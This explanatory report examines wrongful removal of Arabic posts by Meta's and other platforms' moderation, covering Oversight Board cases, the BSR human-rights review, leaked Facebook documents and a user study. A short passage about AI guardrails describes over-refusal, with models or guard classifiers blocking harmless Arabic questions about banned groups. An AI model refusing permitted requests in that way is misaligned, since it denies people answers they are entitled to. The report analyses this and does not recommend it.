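# Wrongful removal of Arabic speech by automated moderation, and what it implies for AI guardrails

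## What does it mean to say that Arabic speech is over-moderated?

Content moderation means deciding which posts on a social media platform break its rules, and what to do about them. Machines now make most of these decisions, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a report by the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews the decisions of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Arabic-speaking journalists, activists and ordinary users have complained for years that platforms take down posts that break no rule. This is usually called over-enforcement. Under-enforcement means leaving prohibited posts up, and a platform can do both in the same language at once. *Content moderation trends in the MENA region* (Aspen and Singh, 2021) describes a Syrian journalist whose account Facebook repeatedly deleted or deactivated. He had reported graphic images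 of slaughtered civilians, posted by journalists close to the Syrian government, and some of those images stayed online.

Most of what outsiders know about such errors concerns Meta, and the easiest way into its machinery is to follow one post through it.

### One post, from upload to appeal

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, which was binding on Meta, describes a video posted on Instagram in the second week of November 2023. The video showed the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City, with people, including children, lying injured or lifeless. A caption in Arabic and English blamed the "usurping occupation", meaning the Israeli army, and tagged human rights and news organisations.

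A classifier, a model that estimates how likely content is to break a rule, first scored the video. The rule here forbade videos showing people's internal organs outside a medical setting. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that after the classifier makes its prediction, a separate system decides whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to human reviewers, whose decisions are used to train the model.

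That second system depends on thresholds, the scores above which it acts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform deletes everything scoring above 0.95 and sends anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a human reviewer. If it lowers the deletion threshold to 0.8, it catches more violations but also deletes harmless posts that a reviewer would have kept. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered its threshold for removing graphic content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, and by 11 December it had not raised it again.

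Meta's system removed the hospital video. The user appealed, and the system rejected the appeal automatically, without a fresh review, because the classifiers were highly confident that the video broke the rule. That confidence suggests that the system might have removed the video even without the lowered threshold. The user then appealed to the Board. After the Board selected the case, Meta looked at the post again and could not tell whether the video showed internal organs. It restored the post, concluding that it should have stayed up behind a warning screen either way because the user had shared it to raise awareness.

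The mistake in this case concerned the video. The system did not take into account the caption, which was also in English, and nobody misread any Arabic. A wrongful removal of an Arabic speaker's post is therefore not always a language error, and a count of such removals will combine language errors with other mistakes.

Meta can also remove a post without making a new judgement of its content. It keeps banks of images and videos that its staff have already assessed, and its systems treat matching uploads in the same way. A wrong entry therefore affects every copy, but so does a correction. After the Al-Shifa case, Meta banked the video so that identical copies would stay up with a warning. Near-matches are riskier. Meta gives the example of an image of a false health headline that becomes true when two words are changed, even though the image looks almost the same to a machine.

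Keyword lists are cruder still, flagging any post that contains a given word. The digital-rights group EFF counts them among the older moderation tools. A Palestinian journalist told Aspen and Singh that Palestinians expect the Arabic words for "protest", "occupation" or "Zionism" to trigger a takedown on Facebook, so they write them in coded forms. This account is good evidence of what users believe, but weaker evidence of what was on any list. A complaint from another user can also start the moderation process, and Meta says its technology may resolve the complaint without human review.

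When Meta removes a post, it usually records a penalty, called a strike, on the user's account. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts* (2024), the first strike on Facebook normally brings a warning, and the next five bring limits on particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the user from posting anything for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for a week and the tenth for thirty days. Violations of the rule on dangerous organisations can bring extra restrictions from the first strike. Meta cancels the strike if it restores the post, but this helps only users whose wrongful removals are discovered. Users can also clear a first, less serious strike by taking a short course on the rules, and those penalised by mistake would have to take the same course. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), users had cleared over two million strikes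 by taking the course by the middle of 2025.

During the Gaza war, Meta withheld strikes against users when it automatically removed posts that matched its banks of content already found to break its rules. The Oversight Board considered this helpful but insufficient, because the posts were still removed.

### How much of this machines do in 2026

TikTok removed 204.5 million videos between July and September 2025, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. Automated systems detected and took down 186.6 million of them, or about 91%. TikTok reinstated 8.95 million videos after further review, about 4% of all removals. The true number of errors is probably higher, because this figure excludes wrongful removals that nobody reviewed.

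Meta is replacing the human reviewers who handled doubtful cases. By June 2026, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had taken over half of all requests for human review, and Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Financial Times reported these figures, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta's internal tests reportedly found that the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. Critics inside the company said that the models had blocked or hidden harmless content and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance, which Meta denies. Even if the test results are right, they are averages, so moderation could still have become less accurate in a particular language.

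Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) says that the company's newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. Arabic was almost certainly among those 80 already, so the other improvement Meta describes, a better grasp of regional slang and cultural context, might help it more. But the published results concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, and are little evidence of how the systems would treat a political joke in Iraqi dialect. Meta also says that people still make the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account, while *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI. Both can be true if most appeals end before they reach a person.

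### What makes Arabic hard to moderate

Arabic is a family of related varieties. Modern Standard Arabic is the formal written one, shared across Arab countries and used in government, schools and news. At home people speak a dialect, such as Palestinian, Iraqi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic, and they also write in it online. The dialects have their own grammar and vocabulary. *A Panoramic Survey of Natural Language Processing in the Arab World* (Darwish, Habash and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "car", which is *sayyaara* in Standard Arabic, *arabiyya* in Egypt and *motar* in the Gulf. It also cites a test in which a leading tool for analysing Standard Arabic correctly found the dictionary form of a word 96% of the time in Standard text, but 64% of the time in Gulf Arabic.

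Spelling adds to the problem. Arabic marks short vowels with optional signs that hardly anyone writes outside religious texts and children's books, so a Standard Arabic word out of context has twelve possible analyses on average. Dialects have no official spelling. Even when people comment online in Standard Arabic, about a third of their words contain a spelling error. Others write Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters and digits, such as a 7 for a sound that English lacks. Arabic script also has no capital letters, so the name Kareem is written the same way as the adjective "generous", which makes rules about named people harder to apply.

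As Darwish and colleagues point out, none of these difficulties is unique to Arabic, and Hebrew spelling is ambiguous too. But Arabic combines them to an unusual degree, and it has few annotated dialect texts for training models. The figures from Darwish and colleagues predate the models Meta is now installing, so they indicate where errors are likely but are a poor guide to how many remain.

The meaning of some words also depends on who is speaking and where. Aspen and Singh heard of a Saudi user who lost a Twitter post about a football match, probably because the word for a goal in his dialect also means roughly "missile". A Libyan academic told them that Twitter had removed a post in which she used a colloquial word for "idiot" in an exchange with another Libyan writer. Egyptians can speak of giving someone a bomb when they mean messing something up for that person. The two removals are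 anecdotes, one of them second-hand, and Twitter explained neither, so the causes are guesses, though I think most Arabic speakers would call them good ones.

A better documented case began in November 2021, when an Instagram account devoted to queer narratives in Arabic culture posted pictures of words used to insult effeminate men. Meta removed the post as hate speech and restored it when the user appealed. After another user reported it, Meta removed it again, then restored it after an internal review, according to the copy of the decision in the legal database CYRILLA. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) found that an exception to the hate speech rule covered the post. The pictures did contain slurs, which were permissible only because of the purpose they served. Words can also have religious senses. *Shaheed*, usually translated "martyr", has so many uses that the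 Board urged Meta to stop removing it automatically whenever it refers to a person on Meta's list of dangerous individuals.

### The rule on dangerous organisations

Many of the disputes over Arabic speech arise from Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy, under which the company designates groups and people with ties to violence and sorts them into two tiers. Tier 1, which includes Hamas, covers hate groups, criminal organisations and terrorist organisations, including those that the United States government lists as such. Tier 2 includes armed groups that fight states or armies without intentionally targeting civilians.

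Users may not glorify a designated group, which means justifying or celebrating its violence. They also may not represent it, for example by claiming membership or running a page in its name, or give it material support, such as money or recruits. For Tier 1 groups, the ban on support also covers passing on the group's official statements. Users may still report news about a designated group, discuss it neutrally or condemn it, but they must make their intent clear. If the intent is unclear, Meta removes the post by default.

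The rule therefore favours deletion when meaning is in doubt, as when a reviewer or a model cannot follow a joke in dialect. It also makes errors harder to count. Meta may remove a photograph of a Tier 1 leader simply because it has no caption, and by Meta's standard that removal is correct. A critic who thinks the rule too broad will still call it over-moderation, and more accurate software would not settle the disagreement.

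### Four outcomes and three rates

Once a rule is fixed, each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | The post breaks the rule | The post is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The system removes it** | True positive: a correct removal | False positive: over-enforcement |
| **The system leaves it up** | False negative: under-enforcement | True negative: correctly left alone |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system blocks. The false discovery rate is the share of blocked items that are harmless. The base rate is the share of all items that break the rule.

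Meta's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. For scale, 0.1% of a hundred billion items would be a hundred million. Since nearly all content is harmless, Meta's figure is close to a false-positive rate. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, which means false discovery rates of about 9% and 8%. Both kinds of figure can be true because they use different denominators, all content and all removals.

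These figures are global, with no breakdown for Arabic. Meta's *Precision* explains that people label samples of removed content in multiple languages, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. If the labellers misread a dialect the same way the classifier did, they will record a wrongful removal as correct.

The table also applies to AI guardrails, the mechanisms that stop an AI system from accepting, producing or doing something prohibited. The two main forms are trained refusal and guard models. With trained refusal, developers train the model itself to decline certain requests, so there is no separate score to inspect or threshold to move. When such a model declines a harmless request, the error is called an over-refusal. A guard model is a separate classifier that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions, and it works much like the classifier that removed the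 hospital video. If someone asks a harmless question in Arabic about a banned group, the guard model might block it before it reaches the main model, or the main model might refuse to answer.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that Arabic speech is over-moderated may mean only that platforms make many errors in moderating it. Individual cases are strong evidence for this. It is also very likely given the number of Arabic speakers online, because even a very accurate system makes many mistakes when it judges enough posts.

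A stronger claim is that moderation has a higher error rate in Arabic than in other languages. Arabic cases alone can't show this, because the comparison also needs errors and totals from another language. Platforms hold those totals, but Aspen and Singh found in 2021 that Facebook, Twitter and TikTok did not break down their published removals by country or language. The main exception is a review that Meta commissioned, which found more over-enforcement per user in Arabic than in Hebrew.

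Deciding whether a difference is unjust takes a moral premise as well as a measurement. One might blame a company for a gap that arose because it spent too little on Arabic dialects, but largely excuse a gap that arose because a war produced a large amount of footage that is hard for anyone to judge. Equal error rates could also be unfair if errors against one group carried heavier penalties or affected more important speech. The Oversight Board reasoned this way about the hospital video. It accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but held that concern for safety does not justify leaning towards removing graphic posts that condemn or raise awareness of possible war crimes.

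## What did the independent human-rights review of Meta find?

Meta commissioned the review comparing its moderation of Arabic and Hebrew after many complaints in May 2021. That month, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, and police raids on the Al-Aqsa Mosque grew into eleven days of fighting between Israel and armed groups in Gaza. Palestinians who posted about these events reported deleted posts, restricted accounts and blocked hashtags. However, the case that led to the call for a review involved a user in Egypt.

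### A shared news item

The Oversight Board's *Shared Al Jazeera post* decision describes the case of a user in Egypt with over 15,000 Facebook followers. On 10 May, the user reposted an item from Al Jazeera's Arabic page about an ultimatum to Israel from the spokesman of the Al-Qassam Brigades, the military wing of Hamas, and added one word, "Ooh". Someone else reported the post as terrorism, and an Arabic-speaking moderator in North Africa removed it under the dangerous organisations policy. The user appealed, but a routing error sent the appeal to a reviewer in Southeast Asia who spoke no Arabic. That reviewer relied on a machine translation and also decided that the post broke the rule. Facebook stopped the user from posting for three days, and from livestreaming or advertising for thirty.

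Al Jazeera's own post stayed up. Facebook gave some prominent accounts, including Al Jazeera's, extra review to prevent mistakes, but this did not cover ordinary users who shared the same item. Facebook restored the user's post after the Board selected the case. It could not explain the two wrong decisions because moderators did not have to record their reasons. The Board found the mistake understandable. Under the rule then in force, moderators treated a quotation from a dangerous group as support for it unless the user explicitly stated another purpose, and the user's comment, "Ooh", did not state one. Human moderators made both decisions, and one of them spoke Arabic, so neither automation nor ignorance of the language can fully explain the removal.

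In September 2021 the Oversight Board recommended that a body with no ties to either side of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict examine whether Facebook had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, including through automation, and that Facebook publish the conclusions. Outsiders could not settle the question themselves. In *Israel/Palestine* (2021), Human Rights Watch described removals it considered plainly wrong, including one of a photograph showing a family's building before Israeli missiles struck it, but it could not verify every complaint without Facebook's data.

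Facebook, which was renamed Meta that October, replied that it had already hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy with more than 300 member companies. In *Oversight Board Selects a case related to an Al Jazeera post*, the company promised results in the first quarter of 2022. BSR (2022) published them on 22 September. More than a dozen civil society groups had protested against the delay a month earlier, according to The Intercept's *Facebook Report Concludes Company Censorship Violated Palestinian Human Rights* (2022).

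### What BSR examined

From September 2021 to April 2022, BSR reviewed only the crisis of May 2021, on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It interviewed Meta employees and people affected by the company's decisions in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere. It also read individual cases of removal and account restriction, and analysed Meta's internal data on Arabic and Hebrew moderation cases from Israel or Palestine, including decisions by both people and machines. BSR used the data to support its qualitative research, by checking what it had learned and helping it understand what had happened on the platforms.

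The review used the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights as its standard, under which companies should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm they are involved in. Meta described the review as rapid due diligence, which it chose over a full human rights impact assessment so the work could start quickly.

### Errors in both languages

BSR found both over-enforcement and under-enforcement in Arabic and Hebrew. Over-enforcement per user was greater for Arabic content, after adjusting for the numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers in Israel and Palestine. Meta also had significantly higher rates of proactive detection for Arabic, meaning its systems more often flagged potentially violating posts before anyone reported them. BSR attributed much of the difference in detection to Meta's rules, which incorporate legal obligations concerning designated terrorist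 organisations, and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

A classifier that scans only one language can wrongly flag posts only in that language, while violations in the other go unnoticed until a person finds them. More detection does not by itself mean more mistakes, however. BSR found that Meta under-enforced its rules more in Hebrew than in Arabic, and attributed this largely to the lack of a Hebrew classifier and the loss of Hebrew-speaking employees and contract moderators in the weeks before the crisis. BSR based this finding on documents and interviews because Meta had no specific measure of the violations it missed.

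Meta also wrongly removed posts from Israeli accounts and wrongly restricted some of those accounts. It failed to remove some incitement to violence against Israelis and some praise of Hamas. Organisations that monitor antisemitism recorded clear violations that Meta had not caught, though BSR could not verify their data independently.

Meta's staff told BSR that cases rose to as much as ten times the normal level on peak days, and that the company had too few reviewers who spoke Arabic or Hebrew to handle the spike.

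Wrongful removals also left users with what BSR called "false" strikes, which had lasting effects. At the time, penalties for less serious violations could make an account harder to find in search or place its posts lower in other people's feeds. Meta told users about the first penalty but not the second. Violations of the dangerous organisations policy, which carried heavier penalties, were prominent in this crisis. Users who had never appealed against a wrongful removal still had the strike on their record when BSR wrote its report.

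Many users complained that fewer people were seeing their posts, and strikes may partly explain this. BSR identified two other possible causes. Meta had deliberately reduced the reach of all repeatedly reshared content in Israel and Palestine, whatever its message, and a fault on Instagram had limited the reach of stories worldwide on 5 and 6 May. BSR did not estimate how much each contributed.

The review concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' rights to freedom of expression, freedom of assembly, political participation and non-discrimination.

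### How the name of a mosque ended up on a block list

BSR described in unusual detail how Meta's software came to hide the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results. A worker in Meta's outsourced services was updating a block list of hashtags, using an updated list of terms from the US Treasury's published names of sanctioned groups. The list included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed Palestinian group that shares its name with the mosque. The worker entered #AlAqsa, omitting "Brigade", the word that distinguishes the group from the mosque. Outsourced staff could add such terms without approval from a Meta employee, so nobody with the relevant expertise had to check the entry before it took effect.

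The timing made the error much worse. Israeli police had entered the mosque during prayers on 7 May, and people were using the hashtag to post about events there. Meta received a report of the block on 11 May and published an explanation the next day.

Besides hiding search results, Instagram removed posts, including an infographic about the situation at the mosque, according to BuzzFeed News, which saw internal messages at the time. An employee who complained was told that the infographic was removed for referring to "alaqsa", supposedly a designated organisation. A member of the policy team then told colleagues that any removal based solely on the mosque's name was an enforcement error. BSR's account of the hashtag list does not explain these removals. The same confusion may have arisen separately through a reviewer, another list or a classifier.

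Columbia Journalism Review reported that Instagram had blamed its moderation algorithms for flagging the mosque's name. In BSR's account, a person made the mistake and software applied it to everyone who used the hashtag. A more accurate Arabic classifier would not have prevented that, but a second check by someone who knew the mosque's name almost certainly would have. Ashraf Zeitoon, a former head of Facebook policy for the Middle East and North Africa, told BuzzFeed News that the explanation was a "lame excuse" because the company employed leading terrorism experts who could tell the two names apart. BSR's account partly answers this objection, because the process did not require any of those experts to see the entry.

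By September 2022, Meta had changed the process so that outsourced staff had to submit proposed keywords to internal teams for approval. A year later, Meta (2023) wrote that it knew of no comparable error since.

### Bias without intent

The Oversight Board had asked whether Meta moderated the two languages without bias, but had not defined "bias". BSR called bias intentional if Meta deliberately treated some people differently, and unintentional if rules that looked neutral, or that existed for legal reasons, affected some people differently.

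The review did not identify any intentional bias, either in the company as a whole or among individual employees, and found no evidence of ethnic or religious hostility on the policy teams. This is fairly weak evidence that there was none, because interviews with a company's own staff are a poor way to discover motives the staff would want to hide. Interviews are better suited to finding out how a process works, and most of BSR's evidence for unintentional bias is about how Meta's processes worked.

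Part of that evidence concerns the rules themselves, which would create disparities even if Meta enforced them with perfect accuracy. Governments' lists of terrorist organisations focus disproportionately on groups and people who identify as Muslim, so a policy that draws on those lists is more likely to affect Arabic speakers. Hamas governs Gaza, and some Palestinian political candidates have links to designated groups. Meta's policy had no exception for praising such a group's work in government, so a Gaza resident who praised a local authority for repairing a road could in principle have broken a rule about terrorism. The penalties for breaking that rule were also especially steep.

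BSR's other reasons concern accuracy. Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Its Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, partly because the dialect is less common and partly because Meta trained them on reviewers' decisions. If reviewers often mistake a Palestinian expression for a threat, the classifiers will learn to do the same. Hebrew is more standardised, and most of its speakers live in Israel, so its reviewers are likely to know the language and the context. BSR listed the higher error rates for Palestinian Arabic and the routing of posts to the wrong reviewers as possible causes for Meta to investigate, but did not test these explanations itself.

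### How much the comparison can bear

BSR found that Arabic speakers suffered more wrongful removals per person than Hebrew speakers, but its report does not show whether they suffered slightly more or many times more. BSR published no error rates or counts because it judged that Meta's data did not meet the standard for detailed disclosure outside the company. The Intercept reported that Meta had deleted Arabic content at a "far greater rate" than Hebrew posts, but BSR's finding concerned only wrongful removals and did not establish that the difference was large.

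BSR also had no independent measure of how much content Meta should have removed (a "ground truth"). Data on how common violations were existed only for whole markets, such as the Arabic-speaking one, and not for Israel and Palestine specifically. BSR therefore used "over-enforcement" to mean only that it had identified mistakes, and it did not explain how mistakes came to be included in its comparison. If Meta's data recorded mistakes mainly when users appealed, errors would look more common in groups that appealed often and less common in groups that had given up on appealing.

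The phrase "per user" raises further problems. BSR explained it as an adjustment for population size, which does not make clear whether it divided by the number of accounts or the number of inhabitants. Neither would account for how much people posted. If the average Arabic speaker wrote three times as many harmless posts about the conflict as the average Hebrew speaker, a system with the same false-positive rate in both languages would wrongly remove three times as many posts per Arabic speaker as per Hebrew speaker. BSR warned that it had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules. A group that posts more violations probably also posts more of the borderline material where mistakes are most likely, such as news reports that quote an armed group.

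The comparison indicates that in May 2021 the average Arabic speaker in Israel and Palestine probably bore a heavier false-positive burden (wrongful blocks and the resulting penalties) than the average Hebrew speaker. BSR did not show that Meta's systems were more likely to misjudge a given harmless post in Arabic than one in Hebrew, though its account of the dialects and classifiers makes this plausible.

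BSR states in its disclaimer that the document should not be treated as an audit and that its conclusions depend on the accuracy of information from Meta and others. The finding is still worth taking seriously because BSR could see internal data that outside critics could not, and it reported a result that was embarrassing to Meta, which had commissioned the work. The data, individual cases and interviews also supported the same conclusion.

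### What critics and Meta made of it

Human Rights Watch and about seventy other organisations welcomed the review in a joint statement but rejected the word "unintentional". They argued that they had warned Meta for years that its moderation harmed Palestinians, and that such harm becomes intentional when a company knows about it and does not act. BSR's definition depends on whether Meta set out to treat people differently, and knowingly leaving a problem alone does not quite meet that test. But the signatories have a strong point about responsibility, because Meta could not claim ignorance of these problems once it had BSR's findings, whatever it knew in May 2021.

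The organisations also thought that BSR had underestimated the Israeli government's role. Israel's Cyber Unit asks platforms to remove posts under their own rules, without a court order. According to the joint statement, it sends Meta tens of thousands of these requests a year, and Meta has historically complied with about 90% of them. But Human Rights Watch had earlier traced a 90% figure to a 2018 report by Israel's State Attorney's office, which covered all platforms together. Human Rights Watch was not aware that Facebook had ever disputed the figure. A high compliance rate means that one side of the conflict had an effective way of getting the other side's posts checked. It does not show that the removals were wrong, since the posts may have broken the rules. Facebook declined to tell the Oversight Board how many requests it had received during the crisis.

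Meta's own summary, *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine*, differs in emphasis from BSR's report. It opens with the good practice BSR had identified and the lack of evidence of intentional bias. It then mentions under-enforcement of incitement against Israelis and Jews, and an unintentional impact on Palestinian and Arab communities, but omits the comparison between Arabic and Hebrew. Meta (2022) wrote in a footnote to its formal response that publishing the document did not mean accepting any of BSR's findings or methods, and it repeated the footnote in each later update. In June 2025, Meta (2025) rejected accusations of bias against its staff and denied removing content merely because a government had asked. It pointed out that no other company had carried out and disclosed an outside human rights review on Israel and Palestine, which is a fair reply to anyone who compares it unfavourably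 with more secretive rivals.

### What became of the 21 recommendations

BSR made 21 recommendations, none of them binding. Meta initially agreed to implement ten and to implement four in part. It said that it would assess the feasibility of six, and declined the remaining one. Its later updates give these totals:

| Published | Implemented | In progress | No further action or updates |
|---|---|---|---|
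| September 2023 | 5 | 10 | 6, including 4 already in place |
| September 2024 | 10 | 5 | 6, including 4 already in place |
| December 2025 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

Most of the last increase in implemented recommendations came from reclassification. Between the second and third updates, Meta completed two more recommendations and began counting the four it considered already in place as "implemented", as it explained in its final update (Meta, 2025).

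The recommendation still in progress is for Meta to disclose how many government requests it receives about content that is legal but may break its rules. Meta says it is still building reliable systems to collect the figures, more than four years after the Board made a similar recommendation in the Al Jazeera case.

Meta dropped four of BSR's recommendations. It will not publish the internal guidance that moderators use to interpret its rules, or fund research into what counterterrorism law requires of platforms. It stopped work on giving users more specific reasons for strikes, citing higher priorities, although it says it already gives specific reasons in the vast majority of cases. Citing limited resources, it also dropped the recommendation to develop a way to track how much content attacks people for a particular characteristic, such as being Jewish or Muslim. The Oversight Board's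 *Multiple Case Decision* on the slogan "From the River to the Sea" had stressed the need for such a method and urged Meta to implement that recommendation in full.

Some of the other recommendations were implemented only in a loose sense. Meta counts a recommendation as complete when it has fully or partly carried out its own commitment, which could be narrower than BSR's proposal. For example, in September 2023 it marked the recommendation to review its ban on praising dangerous groups as complete because it had finished the review, though the revised rule was still months away.

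Meta (2024) revised the rule by replacing its ban on "praise", which critics had called too broad, with a ban on "glorification". The revised rule also allows more political discussion of designated groups in contexts such as elections and peace agreements. Meta still removes unclear references to designated Tier 1 events or ideologies, but no longer gives strikes for them. Separately, in February 2023, it began blocking Facebook users from posting at the seventh strike instead of the second. These changes probably reduced the harm from wrongful removals, even if reviewers and classifiers became no more accurate.

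Meta had launched a Hebrew hostile-speech classifier by September 2022. This addressed the most obvious difference in how it moderated Hebrew and Arabic, but comparing enforcement in the two languages would still require similar measurements in both. Internal documents described in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* contained no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew enforcement. Meta replied that it had several other ways of checking accuracy in Hebrew.

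### Sending Arabic posts to people who understand them

Meta used to treat Arabic as a single language. A Sudanese post could go to any available Arabic moderator, even one who had never lived among speakers of Sudanese Arabic. BSR recommended routing posts by dialect or region. After examining two years of data, Meta concluded that this would make its decisions on the most serious types of content more precise, and it launched a new system in November 2024. The system identifies a post's dialect, then prioritizes sending it to the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta also designed it to adjust to changes in demand, such as a surge of posts during a war.

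Meta published two accounts of the results in December 2025. In its final update on the BSR review, it wrote only that it expected the system to reduce errors. In its human rights report for 2024, Meta (2025) reported that in Sudan, moderators had reviewed more content with higher precision and made fewer errors. Neither document gives accuracy figures from before or after the change. If the claim about Sudan is based on 2024 data, it covers at most two months, during a war that was changing both the volume and the nature of the posts.

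SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, welcomed Meta's recognition that Arabic is not uniform but asked whether the company would use the routing system outside Sudan. Meta's final update describes the system as covering Arabic dialects generally, without listing them. A more basic limitation is that routing can help only posts that reach a human reviewer, not those a classifier deletes automatically. The benefit may also shrink as language models replace human reviewers, unless the models understand the dialects as well as those reviewers do.

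Because of automatic deletion, BSR also recommended that Meta assess whether to build a dialect-specific Arabic classifier. BSR had warned that existing classifiers were likely to misjudge Palestinian Arabic, so it probably meant a model that could detect violations more accurately in a particular dialect. In its first reply, in 2022, Meta instead described a classifier that would identify a post's dialect to help with routing. A year later Meta marked the recommendation complete, saying that after some analysis it would add dialect recognition to its systems.

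This technically satisfied the recommendation, since BSR had asked only for an assessment. But recognising that a post is in Palestinian Arabic is a different task from judging whether it contains a threat. Meta does not report in any of its updates that it has built a violation classifier for Palestinian Arabic, or give an error rate for its existing classifiers on that dialect.

BSR also asked Meta to assess how accurately people and machines enforced the dangerous organisations policy in Arabic, and to address what it found. Meta replied that it already had a "robust accuracy program" covering the Arabic market, and lists this recommendation as one of the sixteen it has implemented. Twelve organisations urged Meta to include data and accuracy metrics in its updates, in a letter published as ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024). The final update, fourteen months later, contained no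 accuracy figures for Arabic.

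## What do leaked documents, user studies and case collections add?

Meta gave no accuracy figures for Arabic in its updates on the BSR review, but its employees had recorded some before the fighting of May 2021. Outsiders learned of them through Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Her lawyers gave redacted copies to Congress, and a group of news organisations obtained these copies, now known as the Facebook Papers. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and helped Politico review some of the documents, dates them to late 2020.

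### The 77% figure

A figure of 77% from the leaked documents still circulates as the error rate of Facebook's Arabic moderation, but published accounts differ on whether human reviewers or algorithms made the errors. The Associated Press (AP) attributed them to human reviewers. Its story, published at length in Dawn as *How Facebook's language gaps muzzle political speech* (2021), describes outsourced Arabic teams, mostly Moroccan, who struggled with other dialects and flagged "inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77 per cent of the time". A shorter version, MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, also attributes the errors to moderators. But SMEX, in an article about online abuse of Arab women, wrote that algorithms had wrongly flagged non-violent Arabic content in about 77% of cases "in some contexts".

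It is also unclear what the 77% is a percentage of. Taken literally, the AP's sentence gives a false-positive rate, meaning that reviewers flagged 77% of harmless Arabic posts. That could be true of harmless posts already queued as suspected terrorist content, but not of all harmless Arabic posts on Facebook, because most everyday posts would then have been flagged as terrorism. Alternatively, 77% could be a false discovery rate, meaning that 77% of the posts flagged as terrorist were harmless. This seems likelier, since Meta usually measures accuracy by checking samples of what it has removed. None of the three accounts gives how many posts Facebook checked.

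Facebook told the AP that it had recruited more staff who knew local dialects over the previous two years, but conceded it had "more work to do" on Arabic.

Other documents that the AP quoted make it likely that Arabic moderation had serious problems, whatever the 77% measured. In one case, reviewers wrongly flagged 90% of a set of posts in Egyptian dialect. The moderation office in Casablanca claimed it could handle every dialect, but a Facebook employee wrote that its staff should not be judging posts from outside North Africa's Maghreb region. Employees also complained that the company relied too heavily on AI filters in the Middle East, which caused "a lot of false positives and a media backlash". These employees were writing for colleagues, so they had little reason to embarrass Facebook in public. But some were asking for more resources for Arabic, which gave them a reason to emphasise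 the failures.

Facebook also recorded that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. The share of errors among all Arabic removals was probably lower, because people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. But reviewers who misread a dialect on appeal would have missed some errors.

The documents also support the opposite complaint, that Facebook removed too little. ISD concluded that the company's AI was not properly detecting hate speech and terrorist content in Arabic. Iraq had the highest volume of reported hate speech in the region, but reviewers knew almost nothing of the Iraqi dialect. Some users got past Instagram's hate speech filter by writing Arabic in a centuries-old style that omits the dots distinguishing many of its letters.

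Such tricks did not reliably protect people who were trying to stay within the rules. Hassan Slaieh, a journalist in Gaza, told the AP that he avoided the usual Arabic words for "martyr" and "prisoner" and put symbols or spaces between the letters of armed groups' names. Facebook still took down his page in 2020, and he had to start over for the seventeenth time. He believed the company had banned him for reporting the news, though the AP's story includes no explanation from Facebook for that decision.

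### Asking Arabic speakers to judge deleted posts

Facebook's internal figures depend on its own judgement of what counts as a mistake. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) asked people from Arab countries to judge deleted posts instead. In late May 2021, one of the researchers posted a survey form on a personal Facebook account with about 10,000 followers, most of them Arabs. The form asked for Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted and that led to a restriction on the user's account.

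People shared the form more than 1,300 times, and the researchers received 588 responses. They kept the 448 that gave the post's exact text and enough detail. Of these posts, 82% concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and 41% were specifically about Hamas or other Palestinian "resistance" groups and figures. To check that people had not invented their submissions, the researchers published ten of the posts from a new Facebook account, which Facebook banned the next day. The ban is weak confirmation, because a new account that suddenly publishes ten such posts might have been banned for looking like spam.

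That November, 106 paid annotators from Arab countries judged the posts, with ten annotators per post. The researchers did not tell them that the posts came from Facebook or had been removed. The annotators worked from an Arabic version of Facebook's rules, condensed into 24 categories, and marked every category that a post violated. They then gave their own opinion on whether the post should be removed. The researchers mixed in 50 test posts with obvious answers and discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 80% of them right.

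Annotators found no violation in 59.4% of the 4,480 judgements. At least seven of the ten annotators found no violation in 53% of the posts, and at least seven found one in 33%. The full headline of the University of Edinburgh's *Walid Magdy finds that deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict* (2025) ends with "broke no rules", which overstates the result. Arab annotators agreed that about a third of the posts broke the rules, even though the posts came from people who mostly thought Facebook had treated them unfairly.

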